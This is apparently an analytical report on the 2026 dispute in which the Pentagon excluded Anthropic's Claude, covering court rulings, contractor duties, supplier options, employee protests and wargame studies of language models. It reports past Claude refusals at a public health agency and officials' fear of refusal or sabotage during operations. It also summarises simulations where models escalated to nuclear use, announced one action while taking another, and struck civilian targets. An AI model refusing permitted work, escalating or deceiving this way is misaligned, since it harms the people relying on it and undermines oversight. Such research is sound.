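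The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even if Anthropic had refused in private. The government-wide ban and the attempted boycott are much harder to explain as a response to a contract term. The courts have left in place roughly what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier and struck down most of the rest, so the overall result makes more sense than the conflicting reasons for it.

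### Awkward facts for the government

In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic's help and to call the company a danger. Lin saw a contradiction, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it. The government could reply that a model supplied without restrictions would no longer be a threat. But if Hegseth seriously feared sabotage, forcing an angry company to keep supplying the model would make little sense.

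The government also kept seeking out the company it had called hostile. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered to selected organisations for defensive work. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, nine days after the appeals court had declined to interfere with the exclusion. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The government gave her no evidence to explain this.

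The armed forces also kept using Claude in operations. Hegseth's own post required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, and Maven was still using it in June, during the war with Iran. This is the least damaging of the facts that are awkward for the government, since nobody can replace software across an armed force overnight, but it does count against Michael's original fear that Anthropic would interfere during fighting. The government also did not report to the court any wrongdoing from an audit for malicious changes to Claude.

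### Awkward facts for Anthropic

Claude's past refusals at the public health agency came from the civilian model, so they are weak evidence of how the version for military customers would behave. They still gave the fear of a refusal at a bad moment some basis in fact.

An Anthropic executive, whom the court papers do not name, raised the use of Claude in a military operation with another Pentagon supplier. RedState reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or objected to the operation itself. Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody tried to intervene. But an officer who heard about the exchange second-hand could reasonably wonder how the company would respond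 to future operations.

Amodei also wrote an internal memo on 27 February that leaked within days. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". Hegseth could not have relied on the memo, because the article that reported it is dated 4 March, the day after he signed. The government still used it in court as evidence of the company's attitude.

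Anthropic's argument that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons also creates some difficulty for the company. Katsas made a similar point about unpredictability but drew the opposite conclusion about who should bear the risk.

### What Anthropic says it lost

Anthropic told Lin that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. If all the measures took effect, the company expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It put the total damage to its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars".

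These are forecasts by Anthropic's executives, and the March injunction kept the harshest measures from taking full effect. The government pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting the company by then. She was right about the boycott, but the exclusion under the 2018 act has survived and was in force all spring, so the growth does suggest that Anthropic can withstand it. The forecast billions in losses would have come mostly from the boycott, which the government never defended in law.

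### What contractors must do

The chief information officer's order applies to all contracts with defence companies, and it tells Pentagon offices to write the ban into current and future ones. A contractor therefore has to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon, including Claude inside someone else's software. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains the standing duties under the 2018 act:

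- check the government's supplier website, SAM.gov, for new exclusion orders at least every three months;
- make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether anything it supplied is affected;
- pass the same duties on to every subcontractor.

The firm adds that the designation applies only to Pentagon purchases. National Law Review refers more broadly to "federal contracts", so a company that serves only civilian agencies should check its own contracts before assuming it is unaffected.

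The hardest question is whether a contractor may use Claude as a tool on Pentagon work if Claude is not part of what it delivers. In the California case, government lawyers agreed that an engineer could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. They also said the Pentagon would not terminate contractors for using Claude on unrelated work. But the concession about Claude Code concerned the designation under section 3252, which Lin has since set aside. The surviving designation rests on another law, which Mayer Brown describes as reaching products and services with "embedded or incidental information technology", so the same answer may no longer hold.

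Suppose a software company has 300 engineers, 40 of whom work on a Pentagon contract. Its safest course is to give those 40 a different coding assistant and keep records showing when they switched. Code that the other 260 wrote with Claude may still end up in a shared library that the Pentagon product uses. The company should ask the contracting officer about this in writing, because only a written answer will help if another official later takes a stricter view.

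Trade associations told Lin in the spring that their members had already seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" without clear guidance. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the appeals ruling has left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. A rehearing could reverse the legal position again, so a company that removes Claude now may want to do so in a way it can cheaply undo.

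### What other suppliers can take from the case

Limits on use are now a legal as well as a commercial risk for any American company that supplies AI to the Pentagon. Before 2026, a supplier that insisted on a restriction risked losing the contract. Now it may also lose the business of every contractor that would have used its product in defence work. This second loss matters more than the first. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared losing billions.

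The majority's reasoning also gives suppliers an odd incentive to write their limits only into the contract. Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, so a company with only contractual limits is somewhat safer from exclusion, although its limits are easier to ignore. A supplier that wants both kinds of limit could let the customer measure the model's refusals before signing. This would not take the supplier outside the majority's definition of manipulation, but it would make it harder for an official to say that nobody knows how the model will behave.

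Staying quiet would probably not have prevented Anthropic's exclusion, because the majority thought the refusal alone was enough to justify it. Its private conduct did help. Lin gave weight to months of polite emails and to Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which made the talk of sabotage look implausible. The executive's question about an operation had the opposite effect. A supplier with doubts about a particular use should raise them with a named official through an agreed channel, and say at once whether it is asking about performance or objecting to the mission.

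A supplier should also be ready to act quickly. The public orders came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the 2018 act allows only 60 days to go to court. Anthropic filed both cases within five days of receiving notice. It had the lawyers and the money to do so, and its civilian customers kept paying while it waited. A start-up that earns most of its income from defence work might run out of money before a court heard its case.

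## Deciding whether to supply, restrict or refuse

Since the appeals ruling of September 2026, an American developer that wants to keep its models out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons risks exclusion as well as the loss of a contract. It has five courses open to it:

- refuse military work, as OpenAI did until January 2024;
- supply with named prohibitions, as Anthropic did until this year;
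- supply for any lawful use, as xAI does;
- supply through an integrator, a company that builds the model into its own military product;
- publish the weights and let anyone use them, as Meta has done with Llama.

Some of these options can be combined. Anthropic sold Claude through Palantir and kept its prohibitions. In November 2024 the data company Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a planning tool. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among the US military's language-model projects.

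| Course | Influence the developer keeps | Income | Legal exposure | Effect on the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None over this customer | None from defence | Low, though Hegseth threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act | They buy from a rival, perhaps later or with a weaker model |
| Named prohibitions | A contract clause, and filters if the developer runs the model | The contract, but exclusion would also cost it defence contractors' business | Highest, since the September ruling | Full use except for a few tasks, with some doubt about where the limits lie |
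| Any lawful use | Persuasion, and filters if the contract leaves them to the developer | The contract | Low with the Pentagon | Full use, within rules that the Pentagon partly writes itself |
| Integrator | Little, because another firm deals with the users | A share of the integrator's sales | An exclusion also covers the integrator's product | Quick access, but dependence on two companies |
| Published weights | None after release | Little, except from support and hosting | Low | Permanent access, the work of testing and repair, and enemies with the same model |

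Income is a weak reason for a large developer to accept terms it dislikes. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, almost nine months after its exclusion, it priced them at $83 and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker. They were falling back towards $83 the next morning, but investors clearly did not think the exclusion had done the company severe damage. The same decision could put a start-up with only military customers out of business.

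### How quickly rivals filled the gap

Developers who supply armed forces often argue that refusing changes nothing because a rival will step in. Rivals did sign quickly in 2026. OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and xAI had agreed the same month. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reports that Google's deal became public on 28 April. By 1 May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks.

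The Pentagon took much longer to replace Anthropic's software than to sign another supplier. Maven was still using Claude in June, and ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil only at the end of August. Anthropic's refusal therefore led to some months of disruption for the Pentagon, although Hegseth's decision to exclude the company, instead of continuing under the old terms, caused much of it.

Smaller companies gained too. Military Times' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reports that EdgeRunner AI got a Space Force contract within weeks of the dispute, after waiting more than a year for it. Its chief executive said he couldn't prove a connection but had "a sneaky suspicion". Smack Technologies, a firm of 19 people, had delivered planning software to the Marine Corps in October 2025 and then heard little. After the dispute, the Marines asked how soon they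 could have it in production. The article calls this an acceleration of more than a year, but the Marines had budgeted production for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, so the gain is probably some months.

The argument from rivals is therefore mostly right about whether the military gets a model, but it is less useful for predicting the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff during Anthropic's talks that he wanted the same safety limits in OpenAI's contract, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. OpenAI then got a surveillance clause close to the one the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The Pentagon had just lost the only model on its most sensitive systems and had reason to be flexible with the next supplier, so Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI negotiate.

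The argument can also become true because companies believe it. If every developer expects the others to sign, each signs, including those that would have preferred a common limit. In an open letter, employees of Google and OpenAI accused the Pentagon of relying on this. The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

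### Influence from the inside

Another common argument is that a supplier can shape how the military uses its model, while a company that refuses has no say. The public evidence for this is thin, and its strength depends on the kind of influence.

Suppliers have some influence over contract wording. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's two prohibitions before the dispute, and OpenAI changed its terms three days after signing. But OpenAI was under heavy public criticism at the time, so it's hard to know what the company would have achieved by private persuasion.

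Suppliers also have influence over the product. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir reportedly added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A company that had refused the work could not have done this. It is probably the best example in favour of staying involved, although the feature came only after people had died.

Evidence that developers influence particular uses is much harder to find. No developer is publicly known to have stopped a military operation or a search after signing. Such a case might well stay classified, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that developers have no such influence.

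Employees who try to shape a company's decision from inside face a similar difficulty. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal and then to improve it. Turner wrote red lines and oversight rules for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them, but says Google never evaluated the proposal. Google signed the contract even though senior managers had insisted the company would not give in and Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This is one side's account, by someone who resigned over the matter.

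A developer that relies on the argument for staying involved should be able to say what it expects to change and by when. Staying involved makes sense if the developer hopes to improve the model's testing or the evidence an officer sees, but the record so far gives little reason to expect that it will prevent a use the contract allows.

### Language models in simulated wars

Anthropic argues that autonomous weapons should be restricted because today's models are not reliable enough to select targets. Several recent experiments are relevant to this claim, though none tests it directly.

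In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models could announce one action and take another. Each model played 14 times, counting games against itself twice.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
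|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The game included random accidents that made a chosen action more severe. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen lesser but still extreme steps. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one, which suggests that a model that seems cautious in testing may behave quite differently under time pressure.

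Payne's game was designed to be won, and 86% of the contests ended in a knockout. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, including one who was fond of risk. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. No people played the same game for comparison.

A much larger study than Payne's found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, with different countries in the deciding role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The results probably differ because these models gave a single recommendation about a crisis, while Payne's faced a long contest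 against an opponent who kept escalating.

The larger study found worrying inconsistency. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had set the models to answer with a fair amount of randomness. A military system could reduce this to make the answers repeatable, but that would not make them right. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

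The study has no correct answers or human answers to compare with. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with teams of American students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions as the crises went on, but the models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so an officer who judges a model by its explanations could miss the escalation. The exercises cover only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and students aren't a standard of good judgment. A 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame.

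Drinkall tested decisions closer to targeting, running 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three picked civilian targets, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average score for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

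*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about military law and doctrine. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and GPT-4o was joint first. A model that answers about 95% of these questions correctly can still choose civilian targets in a simulated war, so a high score is poor evidence that a model will follow the law of war. The models refused very few questions, but the refusals clustered in serious cases, such as when soldiers may open fire.

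The military responds that a person checks the model's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly. They were then given advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

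In the trials where people could check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The researchers cautiously credit military training for the cadets' better result. But the cadets took the test three years after the public, and they were students, not officers in a war. The experiment also measured only errors that people could see, unlike the outdated label on the Minab school, which may not have looked wrong on the screen.

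These results support keeping a person in charge of each strike, and they give buyers good reason to repeat every test many times. The experiments didn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or a version adapted for the Pentagon, so they don't establish how the latest models behave. A drone would also probably choose targets with image-recognition software instead of a general language model. Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons is plausible, but whoever wants to build them is responsible for testing it.

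### The arms race

Some critics object to supplying armed forces with AI at all, because each army that adopts it pushes its rivals to do the same. If one side finds targets in minutes, the other has to decide in minutes too, and both have less time to notice a mistake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves, which illustrates the fear of escalation.

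Supporters of supply reply that democracies need these tools because their adversaries will have them. Researchers linked to China's army have already adapted Meta's Llama model. The tools may also give armed forces a large advantage. Before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues.

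Both sides have a point about the danger, but a refusal by one developer does little to slow the race. The Pentagon had another supplier within a day, and nobody can recall published model weights. The critics' argument better supports agreed limits on particular uses. Some commitments of this kind exist, though without inspections. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks them to train staff not to rely on AI too much.

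The reply about democracies also justifies less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is a reason to supply models for intelligence, logistics and air defence, but hardly a reason to search Americans' location data, which does nothing to keep up with China. Turner similarly argues that Google could help Western democracies compete without accepting every demand from the Trump administration.

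### Letters, resignations and deleted apps

Employees protested at each stage of the 2026 dispute. In February, more than 100 people who work on AI at Google asked Jeff Dean for the same two limits as Anthropic's. A joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff grew from about 225 names to 957 by 4 March, according to the South Korean newspaper report *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026).

The April letter at Google, whose signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, went further and asked the company to refuse all classified work. They argued that only a complete refusal could rule out forbidden uses, because on a classified network these could happen "without our knowledge", as Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* (2026) quotes. This is a fair description of the enforcement problem. News of the signed contract came a day later.

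Resignations followed. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC found others who had left or were preparing to, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

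None of this stopped Google from signing. In 2018, several thousand signatures were enough to end its work on Maven, so employees' influence has clearly weakened, at least over whether to sign. The employees may have influenced the wording, since Google's contract reportedly says its AI "should not" be used for the two purposes Anthropic wanted to forbid.

OpenAI responded more quickly to customers. According to *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026), American users deleted the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate on 28 February, and downloads of Claude overtook those of ChatGPT for the first time. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI announced its amendment on 2 March. Staff were also protesting, so it isn't possible to say whether they or the customers had more influence.

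The boycott does not seem to have lasted. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users in June, faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its share of the AI assistant market did fall, from over 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May (Pearl, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, 2026). Some of those users may have left over the Pentagon deal, but strong rivals would have drawn some of them away anyway. A developer should expect a bad week and some painful departures, and should ask the Pentagon for better terms while its customers are angriest.

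### What the buyer has to weigh

A state that depends on one developer can lose a tool in wartime over a contract dispute. The Pentagon saw this in February, and one of its technologists told Reuters that this had forced it to diversify. A defence ministry can diversify in three main ways, each with a drawback.

A defence ministry can buy from several suppliers at once, as the Pentagon now does. This gives it a fallback and a better bargaining position, but it also has to test every model, get each one approved on each system and train staff to switch between them. The Pentagon's eight contracts provide fewer than eight independent sources, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply computing power on which other companies' models run. Having several suppliers also doesn't help if they all refuse the same thing.

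A government can pay for a national model, or at least support a national company, as France does with Mistral. For a government outside the United States, this reduces the risk that an American developer or the American government will cut off supply. The national model is usually less capable. Few countries could afford to train one at the frontier, so most would have to choose which tasks a weaker model can do well enough.

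It can also keep a copy of an openly published model in reserve, even if it uses a better one every day. But it needs its own engineers to keep the reserve model safe and working, and the Pentagon's unfilled posts in responsible AI suggest that even a rich buyer may struggle to hire them.

Harsh treatment of a supplier may also scare off other firms, and many people in the industry say it will. Before the designation became formal, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon to express concern, according to Outlook Business' *US Tech Industry Pushes Back on Pentagon Move Targeting Anthropic*. Investors in Anthropic contacted people in the administration to calm the dispute. In March, 199 founders, engineers and investors asked the government to withdraw the designation. Jack Shanahan, the former director of Project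 Maven, called the exclusion short-sighted and said "We're going to regret this decision someday", as Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup'* (2026) reports.

Some of these statements come from people with money at stake. Amazon, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic. Firms' actions suggest the opposite. Eight firms signed within about nine weeks of the exclusion, and investors began calling small defence AI companies they had previously ignored.

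Contract lists don't settle whether firms are staying away, because they leave out those that decide never to bid. Firms with large civilian businesses and strong views about how customers should use their products are the most likely to stay away, while a start-up that depends on defence work will accept almost any terms. The Pentagon could end up with plenty of suppliers but fewer that are willing to tell it about a problem.

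GAO could survey AI developers about what deters them from selling to the Pentagon, as it did with other innovative companies in 2017, and ask whether the Anthropic case has changed their plans. In the meantime, a ministry that wants to reassure suppliers could write into its contracts that a disagreement over use will end in an orderly handover, and that it will use security designations only when there is evidence of sabotage or foreign control.
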